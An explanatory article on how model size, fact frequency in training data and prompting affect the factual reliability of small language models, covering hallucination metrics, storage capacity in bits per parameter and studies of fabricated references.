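# How model size and few-shot examples affect the factual reliability of small language models

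## What factual reliability means and how it is measured

Language models are programs that continue text. People use them to answer questions, summarise documents and write code, and much of the output consists of statements about the world, such as dates, names, causes and prices. Factual reliability is how far a user can depend on those statements. It covers how often they are true and how often the model declines to answer when its answer would have been false.

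Reliability is a particular problem for small models, which can run on a phone or a laptop. They often state false things fluently and confidently, and they occasionally produce nonsense. A user can switch to a larger model or put a few solved examples before the question. Either change may fix one kind of failure but not another, because a false answer can arise in several ways. The model may never have stored the fact during training. It may have stored the fact but fail to produce it in response to a question. (A fact counts as *encoded* if the model can reproduce it in at least one favourable context, whether or not it can answer questions about it.) It may lack the fact and answer anyway. Or it may start a long answer accurately and make errors some paragraphs later.

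### From a question to an answer

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It stores what it learns in numbers called *parameters*. Even a small model has hundreds of millions or billions of them, and "8B" in a model's name means it has eight billion. During training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable.

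Given the text "The capital of Mongolia is", the model converts the tokens into lists of numbers, combines them with its parameters through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If training was successful, the first token of "Ulaanbaatar" gets most of the probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the model produces a token that marks the end. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects each pick. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, but at higher values the same model may answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next.

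The model generates an answer using parameters that make some continuations likelier than others, without looking up the fact in a stored list. It follows the same procedure when the fact is missing. If a prompt asks for the capital of an invented country, the model still computes a probability for every token, and the likeliest continuation may well resemble a city's name. The model answers "I don't know" only if training or the prompt has made that string of tokens likelier than a guess.

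Researchers call a question *closed-book* when the model must answer it from its parameters, without a search engine or a supplied document. Supplying a document changes the task from recall to reading, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

Developers usually release a model in two versions. The *base model* has only learned to continue text. Given a question on its own, it may answer or it may add more questions, since its training text contains many quiz sheets. The *instruction-tuned model* is the same model after further training on requests and suitable responses. This training affects both the form of the answers and how readily the model declines to answer.

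The text that a user gives the model is the *prompt*. A *zero-shot* prompt contains the question and perhaps some instructions. A *few-shot* prompt shows some solved examples first:

```
Country: Peru. Capital: Lima.
Country: Kenya. Capital: Nairobi.
Country: Mongolia. Capital:
```

The most likely continuation of this pattern is the name of a city followed by a full stop, which is why few-shot prompts are useful with base models. The examples change only the text from which the model predicts and leave its parameters unchanged, an effect that researchers call in-context learning. Neither example contains the answer for Mongolia. Lima and Nairobi show what kind of answer to give, and if they help with the fact itself, they must do so by making something already in the parameters easier to retrieve.

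### Small and open-weight models

Small language models have no official size limit. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *OnionEval*, a test of hallucination in small models, set it at 10 billion parameters, a sensible limit because models below it fit on ordinary hardware. An 8B model takes up about 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, and about four gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter.

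A *mixture-of-experts model* uses only some of its parameters for each token, so whether it counts as small can depend on whether we count its total or active parameters. MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, has 15 billion parameters in total and activates 2.77 billion of them per token, according to an article on its release by Artificial Analysis (2026), which benchmarks AI models. It is small by active size but not by total size, which determines how much memory it needs.

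An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters (also called weights) anyone can download and run. To meet the definition of open-source AI, a model must also come with information about its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases met this requirement. Researchers can use the weights to measure the probability that a model gives to each possible answer, but they need the training text itself to count how often a fact appeared there and identify *long-tail facts*, which training text seldom mentions.

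Several families of small open-weight models were current in late 2026. Google's Gemma 4, released in April, includes two models for phones and similar devices, E2B and E4B. The E stands for "effective" parameters (Willison, *Gemma 4*, 2026). The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026) reported that the smaller one runs on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card. OpenBMB offers a 2B version of MiniCPM5. On 30 November, the research institute Ai2 released Olmicro, five base models from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, together with the training data and code. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents them as a way to study language models on modest hardware. A day later, Ai2 released DR Tulu 2, a 4B model that its *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes as a research agent trained to search for information. Older Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, mostly between 3B and 9B, are still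 relevant because published experiments used them.

### False, unfaithful and incoherent text

*Hallucination* is the usual word for a false statement that a model presents as fact. Writers also use it for quite different faults, so two hallucination figures may measure unrelated things. In the narrow sense, which is the useful one for factual reliability, the statement contradicts facts about the world, as in "The capital of Canada is Toronto."

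A model can also be *unfaithful* to a text that the user supplied. If a memo moves a meeting to Thursday and the model's summary has it on Friday, the summary is unfaithful, and anyone can check this using only the memo. A faithful summary can still be false. If the memo wrongly names Toronto as the capital of Canada, a faithful summary repeats the error. A summary that replaces Toronto with Ottawa without noting the change is unfaithful to the memo, even though it is true.

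*Incoherence* is a breakdown in the text itself, as in "The capital of Canada is the city of the capital of the city of the capital". That sentence makes no claim to check, so it is not false. Small models are prone to such loops, but readers spot them at once, which makes them less dangerous than a fluent false statement such as "The capital of Canada is Toronto".

Factual errors can overlap with other kinds of failure. Sun and colleagues distinguish hallucinations that conflict with the input, with facts, and with the model's own earlier output. An answer that places the Canadian government in Ottawa and two paragraphs later in Toronto is of the third kind, but it is factually wrong as well as incoherent. The researchers also count true but irrelevant replies against a model's accuracy, along with wrong ones. For example, a model asked whether Toronto is the capital of Canada may reply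 that Canada is a country. Grading this way is reasonable, but it means that a lower score does not necessarily reflect more false beliefs about the world or even more false sentences.

### Accuracy, hallucination rate and the Omniscience Index

The simplest measure is *accuracy*, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Accuracy treats a wrong answer the same as an admission of ignorance, so a model can raise its score through lucky guesses and never lose by guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark designed to address this, with 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The zero-shot prompt instructs the model to give only the answer and states that saying it does not know is better than answering incorrectly.

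A second model then sorts each reply into one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain without checking a source counts as not attempted. Unlike the answering prompt, the grading prompt is few-shot, with seven graded examples. Some decisions are debatable; one of the examples grades "1.5" as incorrect when the reference answer is the software version "1.5.0".

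From the counts of these grades come three measures:

- Accuracy = correct / all questions
- Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + declined)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions that the model answers wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. It therefore differs from both the share of all questions that the model gets wrong and the share of its answers that are false. The Omniscience Index runs from −100 to 100. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and declining leaves the score unchanged.

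Take two imaginary models and 100 questions, with no partially correct answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15 | 40 |
| Wrong | 20 | 50 |
| Declined | 65 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 15% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 20/85 = 24% | 50/60 = 83% |
| Omniscience Index | −5 | −10 |
| Wrong answers among those attempted | 20/35 = 57% | 50/90 = 56% |

Which model is more reliable depends on the measure. B is much better on accuracy, but A is better by an even wider margin on hallucination rate and slightly better on the index. Someone deciding whether to believe a single answer has no reason to prefer either model, because a little over half of the answers each one attempts are wrong.

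The models' ranking on the index depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues set it equal to the reward for a right answer, and they suggest that a later version could halve it. With half a point off for each error, A would score 15 − 10 = 5 and B would score 40 − 25 = 15, putting B ahead. The two models tie at a penalty of about 0.83. In a pub quiz, where wrong answers carry no penalty, B is the better choice. For drug doses the penalty should be far above one point, and both models would then score below zero, which is worse than using no model.

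A model that declines every question scores 0 on the index, which is higher than both A and B and would place fourth among the 36 models in the original test. With a full-point penalty for wrong answers, a guess raises the expected score only if it has more than an even chance of being right. With a half-point penalty, it needs more than a one-in-three chance. A model whose guesses mostly fall below the threshold can therefore score higher by declining to answer.

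A model's hallucination rate can rise even when the model has become more useful and makes no more false statements. Suppose model A learns 20 of the facts on which it used to decline, and nothing else changes. It now has 35 right, 20 wrong and 45 declined. The number of wrong answers is the same as before, but the hallucination rate has risen from 24% to 31% because the denominator, the number of questions not answered correctly, has fallen from 85 to 65. The raw counts are therefore worth checking before drawing any conclusion from the rate.

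All of these scores also depend on the questions, and the same model will score very differently on a benchmark of long-tail facts than on one about capital cities. Jackson and colleagues filtered their questions so that only an expert in the field would be likely to know the answers, and a model that scores 15% on them could still do far better on everyday facts.

Ideally, a model declines the questions it would otherwise get wrong. Whether it can do so depends on its *calibration*, the match between its confidence and how often it is right. Of the answers to which a well-calibrated model gives 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. Such a model can use *abstention*, or declining to answer, to avoid errors if it declines when its confidence is low. A low hallucination rate does not prove that a model does this. Suppose model B tossed a coin before each answer it was going to give, and declined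 on heads. On average it would end up with 20 right, 25 wrong and 55 declined. Its hallucination rate would fall from 83% to 31% and its index would rise from −10 to −5, level with A's, although the coin toss is unrelated to whether an answer is correct. Only the bottom row of the table would show no improvement, since 25 of the 45 remaining answers would be wrong, which is still 56%.

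## How many facts a model can store

The number of facts a model can store in its parameters limits how many closed-book questions it can answer correctly without guessing or inferring. Researchers measure this capacity in *bits per parameter*.

The number of bits needed to store a fact depends on how many values it could have had. If there are n equally likely values, it takes log₂ n bits, so two values take one bit and eight take three. A birth month takes about 3.6 bits and a random six-digit number about 20.

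A counting argument shows that a model's parameters limit how many facts it can store. A model with W parameters of b bits each has 2^(bW) possible settings. Suppose it must be able to learn any set of answers to K questions, each with V possible answers. There are V^K such sets and each needs its own setting, so bW must be at least K × log₂ V. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), a study of how language models store facts, gives a proof of this kind. The bound means that a 16-bit parameter can hold at most 16 bits of facts, but experiments are needed to measure how much of that capacity training uses.

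### Counting bits in invented biographies

It is hard to measure how many facts a released model can store, because outsiders rarely know which facts its training text contained or how often. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by using biographies of invented people. A program gave each person a name and drew a gender, birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer at random. It then wrote the biographies from sentence templates, 50 for each attribute, so that the same facts recurred in different words. The researchers trained models from scratch on only this text. Most used a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI design from 2019, with between 1 million and 0.5 billion parameters. The number of people ranged from 10,000 to 10 million.

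Random draws make the information easy to count. There were 67,200 possible birth dates (16.0 bits), 200 cities (7.6), 300 universities (8.2), 100 subjects (6.6), 263 employers (8.0) and two genders (1), which comes to about 47.6 bits per person before counting the name. After training, the researchers measured how much of this each model had retained, using the probability that it gave to the true values:

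- Bits recovered for one attribute = log₂(number of possible values) + log₂(probability of the true value)
- Bits per parameter = bits recovered for all people, including their names / number of parameters

A model with no information about someone's university gives the right one a probability of 1/300 and scores zero bits. A probability of 1/2 scores 7.2 bits, and certainty scores the maximum of 8.2. Partial information therefore raises the score even when the model's most likely answer is wrong.

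When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Deep and shallow models did about equally well, as did the newer Llama and Mistral designs. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. A model can see a famous fact thousands of times in a single pass through its training data, since a large web collection may repeat it that often. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) repeated the 1,000-exposure test on models of 1 to 40 million parameters and again found about 2 bits per parameter. Running the text through the same layers four times, a technique that improves reasoning, did not increase storage.

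The models could also use most of the facts they had stored to answer new questions. Allen-Zhu and Li trained them further on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked about the other half. Accuracy on these new questions fell by about a sixth in models that had stored as many facts as they could hold.

People who run small models at home often use *quantised* versions, which store each parameter in fewer bits. Allen-Zhu and Li found that quantising from 16 bits to 8 after training had a negligible effect on capacity, while going down to 4 bits cut it to about 0.7 bits per parameter. On those figures, the best choice for storing facts in four gigabytes of memory would be a 4B model at 8 bits, which could hold 8 billion bits of knowledge, compared with 5.6 billion for an 8B model at 4 bits and 4 billion for a 2B model at 16 bits.

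That comparison may overstate the harm from 4-bit quantisation, because it used only one quantisation method and models filled with as many facts as they could hold. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested 27 released models of 0.35B to 14B parameters by asking them to define 429 rare English words. A common 4-bit format did no clear damage to any model of 1B or more. With heavier compression, to about 2.6 bits per parameter, models under 2B lost between 20% and 67% of the definitions they had got right, while the 7B Qwen2.5 lost only 3.6%.

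The capacity of a mixture-of-experts model seems to depend more on its total parameters than on how many it uses for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a design with 32 experts that used under 9% of its parameters for each token. Its capacity per parameter, counting all parameters, was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model. If this holds for released models, one that has 15 billion parameters and uses under 3 billion for each token has room for far more facts than an ordinary 3B model.

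### Why other experiments give other figures

Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that a model can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on sequences of random tokens, which contain no general patterns to learn, and measured how many bits of the data each model had memorised. As they enlarged the dataset, this total rose and then levelled off, and they took the level it reached as the model's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit ones, so doubling the precision increased it by only about 9%.

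Much of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter probably comes from what counts as stored. Every token in a random sequence is new information, so all of it counts. A biography is mostly ordinary English, which the model has to learn to write but which doesn't count, and the model must also connect a name to the right employer however the sentence is worded. The training procedures differ as well. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' approach to random labels and got only 0.78 bits per parameter, which it presents as storage achieved in training, not an upper limit. Each of these figures therefore applies to a particular kind of model, training procedure and data, and none holds for every model.

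A study from October 2026 seems to conflict with all of these figures. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that could memorise a dataset without error. Each fact had the form (Paris, capital of, France), but with a random last item. They tuned the training settings extensively and allowed up to 40,000 exposures to each fact. For datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the necessary *width* (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. On their fitted curve, 64 times as many facts (49,920 instead of 780) needed only about 2.3 times the width. At that rate, a small model could seemingly hold an enormous number of facts.

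Width is only part of a model's size. A transformer also has an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Basareh and colleagues gave each entity its own token, so the table grew with the dataset. At 49,920 facts, it made up 99% of the model's parameters. The other 4,617 parameters could not have held the facts, which amount to about 700,000 bits, or roughly 150 for each of those parameters. With the table included, the six largest datasets come to 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

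In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) explain how a table can store facts. In their small transformers, each subject's list of numbers encoded its attributes, and a small network picked out the attribute requested in the prompt. With suitable new lists, the same network could handle an entirely new set of facts without further training. A released model has a fixed vocabulary and splits most names into several tokens, so its table cannot have a row for every person or company.

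Basareh and colleagues also showed that measured capacity depends on the training settings. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the parameters outside the table had to grow faster than the number of facts. A low capacity figure may therefore reflect poor training more than a limit on what the model can store.

### From bits to facts

The number of facts a model can store depends on how many bits each fact takes. For example, if each fact takes 50 bits, a 1B model that stores 2 bits per parameter can hold 2 billion bits, or 40 million facts. At the same rate, an 8B model can hold eight times as many.

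| Storage condition | Bits per parameter | Most facts in a 1B model | Most facts in an 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures | 2 | 40 million | 320 million |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 20 million | 160 million |
| 1,000 exposures, then 4-bit quantisation | 0.7 | 14 million | 112 million |

Fifty bits is a high estimate for a single attribute, since all six attributes of an invented person total 47.6 bits. It is less of an overestimate if the model must also learn an unfamiliar name, because identifying one of the 160 million possible names in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment takes 27 bits. If each fact took 25 bits, every count in the table would double, but the 8B model would still hold eight times as many facts as the 1B model.

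In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 0.5B parameters to complete entries in a table of real companies, such as each company's founding date and legal representative. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts of which a model could reproduce at least 95% exactly. Capacity grew linearly with model size, and a line fitted to the smallest models correctly predicted the capacity of a model about eight times larger. Capacity also grew with more passes through the data (*epochs*), but the gains shrank and it levelled off at around 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models could hardly memorise any facts to the 95% standard.

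The same linear growth appeared with facts from Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion statements. Lu and colleagues estimated that storing all of them would take a model with about 1,000B parameters, excluding the embedding table, and 100 epochs of training. At that rate, about 67 parameters per statement, an 8B model could store 120 million statements, or 0.8% of Wikidata. The estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from models of at most 0.5B parameters to one about 2,000 times larger. The parameter count is probably also too high for a model trained to saturation, because 100 epochs is well short of the point where capacity levels off.

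Allen-Zhu and Li, by contrast, suggest that a well-trained 7B model could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The two claims are compatible, since Wikidata's 15 billion statements would take 750 billion bits at 50 bits each, while a 7B model holds 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that Wikipedia and the textbooks contain 20.5 billion words. They then judged, without measuring it, that this text holds fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is less than 0.7 bits per word.

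Models may also store the same fact more than once. Lu and colleagues found that learning a fact in both directions, from company to registration number and from number to company, took about as much room as learning two unrelated facts. The same was true of learning the founding dates of two companies and the gap between them. Rewording a fact takes less extra room. Allen-Zhu and Li had a language model write 40 versions of each biography, and the capacity of models trained on them fell only slightly. Larger changes of format may take more room. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026), a 35M-parameter model was trained on both biographies and question-and-answer pairs about the same invented people. The two formats competed for capacity, and the model learned the question-and-answer pairs almost perfectly but learned the biographies less well as a result.

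### What carries over to released models

Web text repeats some facts millions of times and others once or twice, rather than every fact 1,000 times, and this unevenness lowers the number of facts a model can state correctly. In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) showed that when the training data contain more facts than a model can hold, accuracy falls below what its capacity would allow, and falls further when some facts appear much more often than others. They addressed this by removing some facts and evening out the frequencies of the rest. A 110M model trained on Wikipedia text selected in this way memorised 1.3 times as many facts as one trained normally, matching a 1.3B model trained on the full text. So with ordinary training, a model about twelve times larger learned only about 30% more facts, far less than the linear growth in the controlled experiments.

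Training text full of one-off facts is especially harmful to a model's capacity to store useful ones. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much text about other invented people, most of whom appeared only once. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, capacity for the useful facts was 20 times lower than without the extra text. Extra text that repeated the same few facts did no damage. Putting a special marker before the useful biographies reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold, and the researchers suggest that a web address at the top of a page could work the same way.

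A released model also needs its parameters for grammar, translation, arithmetic and other tasks. When Lu and colleagues trained models to classify text and memorise facts at the same time, the models memorised fewer facts. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, argue that training favours language and reasoning over facts because they improve the model's predictions more. Nobody has measured what share of a released model's capacity is left for facts, so the 40 million in the worked example is best read as an upper limit for a 1B model under good conditions, and the true number could be much lower. The link between size and knowledge is still strong enough that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses factual recall to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret.

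A capacity limit does not determine how a model responds when asked for a fact it lacks. Two 1B models could store the same facts, but one might decline questions about any other fact while the other guessed. However, Guo and Li show that limited memory can favour false confidence. They consider an idealised model that must judge whether statements are true when plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber random facts. If the model accepts every fact, it needs log₂(1/ε) bits per fact to keep the share of falsehoods it also accepts down to ε. With one bit per fact it accepts half of all falsehoods, and with ten bits it accepts about one in a thousand.

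Guo and Li prove that when a model has too little memory for all the facts, its best strategy under the usual way of scoring predictions in training is to remain confident about every fact and equally confident about some falsehoods, rather than forget some facts or express doubt about all of them. They saw this tendency in small transformers trained on random strings and in larger models trained further on real book numbers. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) uses a related model of random facts and finds that a stricter threshold for accepting statements reduces false acceptances only by rejecting more true statements. Both results concern true-or-false judgements from memory. Bits per parameter alone cannot predict a hallucination rate, because answering an open question is a different task and developers can train a model to decline.

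## How size and the frequency of a fact together determine recall

A model's capacity limits how many facts it can store, but which facts it stores depends largely on how often each appeared in the training text. Two studies from late 2022 showed this by testing models on obscure people, places and works.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176B parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts are rough, since only a third of the 300 documents the researchers read as a sample contained enough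 information to answer the question.

On a second question set, people who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, so models' lower accuracy on rare facts is probably not due to harder questions. The researchers also trained a 4.8B model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped most on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the documents caused the correct answers.

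*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai et al., 2022) introduced PopQA, 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, and measured each subject's popularity by the monthly page views of its Wikipedia article. Larger models did much better on popular subjects but only slightly better on the 4,000 least popular, where a 6B model scored 15%, a 20B model 16% and a version of OpenAI's far larger GPT-3 19%. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since a name can suggest a nationality and "red" is often right for questions about colour.

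Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models recalled rare facts better, but that accuracy improved very slowly with size. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, each tenfold increase in BLOOM's size raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Extending that trend, they estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM.

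### A formula for recalling references

Unlike the two studies above, *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) combines size and frequency in one formula. It does so for scholarly references, which are easy to check against databases. The researchers asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly literature, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. The main analysis covers 3,661 references from 16 *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token. These models have between 1B and 405B parameters and come from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families.

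An automated service called SourceVerify compared each reference with database records, field by field. The title and the identifier (such as a DOI) each have a weight of 0.25, the authors 0.20, and the year and the journal or publisher 0.15 each. A matching field adds its weight, a contradicted field subtracts it, and a missing field is left out of the calculation. A reference with the right title, authors and journal but the wrong year and no identifier therefore scores (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.6. Negative totals count as zero. The researchers multiplied this score by 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on the work's relevance to the topic, and called the result *quality*, which gives partial credit, unlike accuracy.

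Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four authors checked its reliability. Their verdicts matched SourceVerify's on 94.4% of 288 references, and SourceVerify never passed a fabricated reference as real.

The formula is based on a theory of how a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Each concept corresponds to a direction in a space, and with more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap. Retrieving one concept therefore also retrieves a little of the others, which acts as noise. In a space of N dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so a hundred times as many dimensions reduce the overlap to a tenth. A concept that appears often in training has a stronger signal, and the model recalls it if that signal exceeds the noise. A larger model has less noise, so it can recall rarer concepts.

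Smith and colleagues assume that the signal grows as a power of frequency and that the noise shrinks as a power of model size. The logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio is then a sum of two terms, one for size and one for frequency. Fitting the weights to the data gave:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions. The paper does not state the unit, but counting single parameters would give every model a near-perfect score. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, which stands in for how often the training text covers it. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The researchers chose it because it is convenient and fits the data, but their theory does not require it.

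For an 8B model on climate change, which has 1.2 million works, the sum is 1.34 + 2.80 − 5.19 = −1.05, and σ(−1.05) is 0.26. The same calculation for other sizes and topics gives:

| Topic | Works | 1B | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 8.6 million | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Climate change | 1.2 million | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Voter turnout | 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
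| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Having a tenth as many works on a topic lowers the sum by 0.46, and doubling the number of parameters raises it by about 0.45. So a model has to be about twice as large to do equally well on a topic ten times rarer. By the same formula, a topic needs about 800 works for a 405B model to score 0.5, about 220,000 for a 70B model, and about 240 million for an 8B model, which is nearly 28 times the number of works on energy.

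### From fabricated references to obscure papers

Smith and colleagues call the three parts of the curve the floor, the ramp and the ceiling. On the floor, models have learned the format of a reference but almost none of the content, and they fill the format with common names and titles. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, of which SourceVerify could verify 22. Eight of its nine references on political science were to one book, Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different years. Qwen3 8B's 236 references had only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

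The prompt probably encouraged this. It required ten references and forbade commentary, so a model that could recall only three had no way to indicate this without breaking the instructions. The results therefore show what small models produce when they have to answer, but do not measure how often the same models would decline if allowed to.

In the range where recall is still improving, reference quality rises steadily with both model size and the frequency of the fact. SourceVerify fully verified 30% of the references from Llama 3.1 8B, 63% from the 70B version and 72% from the 405B version. The share it could not verify fell from 42% to 18% to 13%. Many of the remaining references were real papers with a wrong detail, such as the year or journal.

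Larger models also list less famous papers. Among correctly recalled references, the median paper from Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, while the median from the 405B version had 806. This fits the idea that a small model can recall a paper only if it has been mentioned many times. The comparison covers only the ten dense models with at least 50 usable references, so it doesn't apply to models with recall near zero.

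Common topics have little left to gain once scores are near the ceiling. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion total parameters, had the highest overall score, 0.85. It scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on rural school dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, and rounding does not fully explain the difference. Both figures are far above the 405 billion parameters of the largest model in the fit, so the estimate is useful only as an order of magnitude.

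### How well the formula fits

The formula accounts for 60% of the variation among the 384 scores, one for each combination of model and topic (R² = 0.60). Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18%. Scoring only whether the title was exactly right gave almost the same fit, so the partial-credit scheme probably doesn't explain the remaining 40%.

Much of the rest comes from differences between models of the same size. Averaged over the 24 topics, the formula gives 0.17 for any 8B model, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.05. Llama 3.1 8B also beat Gemma 3 27B, which scored 0.22. Smith and colleagues suggest that training data and methods explain such gaps, but they had no access to any of the models' training text.

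The fit includes only two other models under 10B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 4B, and both scored 0.08. The formula poorly predicts how any particular small model will do, since three of the four scored at the floor and the fourth scored well above the curve. Size and frequency account for more of the variation within a single model family, but each family has only three to six models. The published margins of error are also too narrow, because they treat the 24 scores from each model as independent.

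The direction of the frequency effect is much more certain than its magnitude. Quality rose with the number of works on a topic in 37 of the 38 models, including mixture-of-experts and closed models. But all the questions were in English and used the same zero-shot prompt, and other settings could change the coefficients. For instance, reasoning before answering raised Qwen3 8B's score from 0.05 to 0.11 but lowered Qwen3 14B's from 0.23 to 0.17.

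### Other facts and other measures of frequency

The number of works on a topic indirectly measures how often a model saw a particular reference. A topic with ten times as many works has more papers to cite, but each paper isn't necessarily mentioned ten times as often. The models also chose which references to list, so they could have picked the most famous ones.

Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, used each paper's citation count instead. Among 81 references from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that pointed to real papers, references matched the true record more closely as the logarithm of the citation count rose (r = 0.75). Niimi concludes that the model recalls papers almost word for word once they have about 1,000 citations. That seems too strong, because in a manual check of all 100 references, those above the median of 818 citations averaged only 1.2 out of 2, so many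 still contained errors.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) give the best counts of how often facts appear in small models' training text. They used software to label the people, places and other entities in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and trained models of 170M, 600M and 1B parameters on that text. The number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a PopQA question predicted the 1B model's accuracy better than page views did. Larger models did better on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but size had little effect on rarer ones.

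One of these models answered 7.4% of PopQA correctly overall, but 66% of the questions whose subject and answer often appeared together. OLMo-2-1B, a released model trained on far more text, got 13.9% overall and 74% on such questions. A 1B model can therefore be right about most common facts and still score poorly on a test full of rare ones.

Popularity does not always make such a difference. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of longer answers about rivers, natural disasters and cars. A Llama model fell from 0.39 on well-known rivers to 0.15 on obscure ones, and from 0.48 to 0.18 on disasters, but scored about the same on well-known cars (0.33) and obscure ones (0.35). In *Beyond Questions* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 produced 35% of the known facts about the least popular subjects and 47% of those about the most popular, whereas Llama 4 Scout produced about 9% for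 every group. A score of 9% has little room to fall, but a floor effect can't explain why the share of Llama 4 Scout's statements that were correct also barely changed, staying between 43% and 46%. This may be partly because the study measured popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about each subject.

### Why rare facts need a larger model

Smith and colleagues could not vary how often a fact appeared in training, so their data show only a correlation. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) had already done so in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, by training models on ordinary web text mixed with biographies of invented people and varying the proportions of the two.

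The models learned almost none of the biographies until these reached a certain share of the training text, and then suddenly learned most of them. A 410M model scored near zero when biographies made up 30% of the text or less, but about 80% when they made up 40%. Training for longer barely helped below that share. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a 70M model had learned almost none of 320,000 biographies after seeing each about 3,000 times. By Allen-Zhu and Li's figures, that was ample exposure for a model this size to store them all, but their models were not also trained on web text.

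Gu and colleagues explain that the threshold arises because rare facts compete with the general patterns of web text for a model's capacity. A small model improves its predictions more by learning the patterns, but a larger one has already learned the most useful patterns, so it gains more from learning a rare fact. Removing some facts from the training data can therefore improve recall, because the remaining facts appear more often. When the researchers kept 56% of a set of 1.28 million biographies, a 410M model's accuracy on the whole set rose from near zero to 40%. At 62.5%, each biography appeared too rarely, and accuracy was again near zero.

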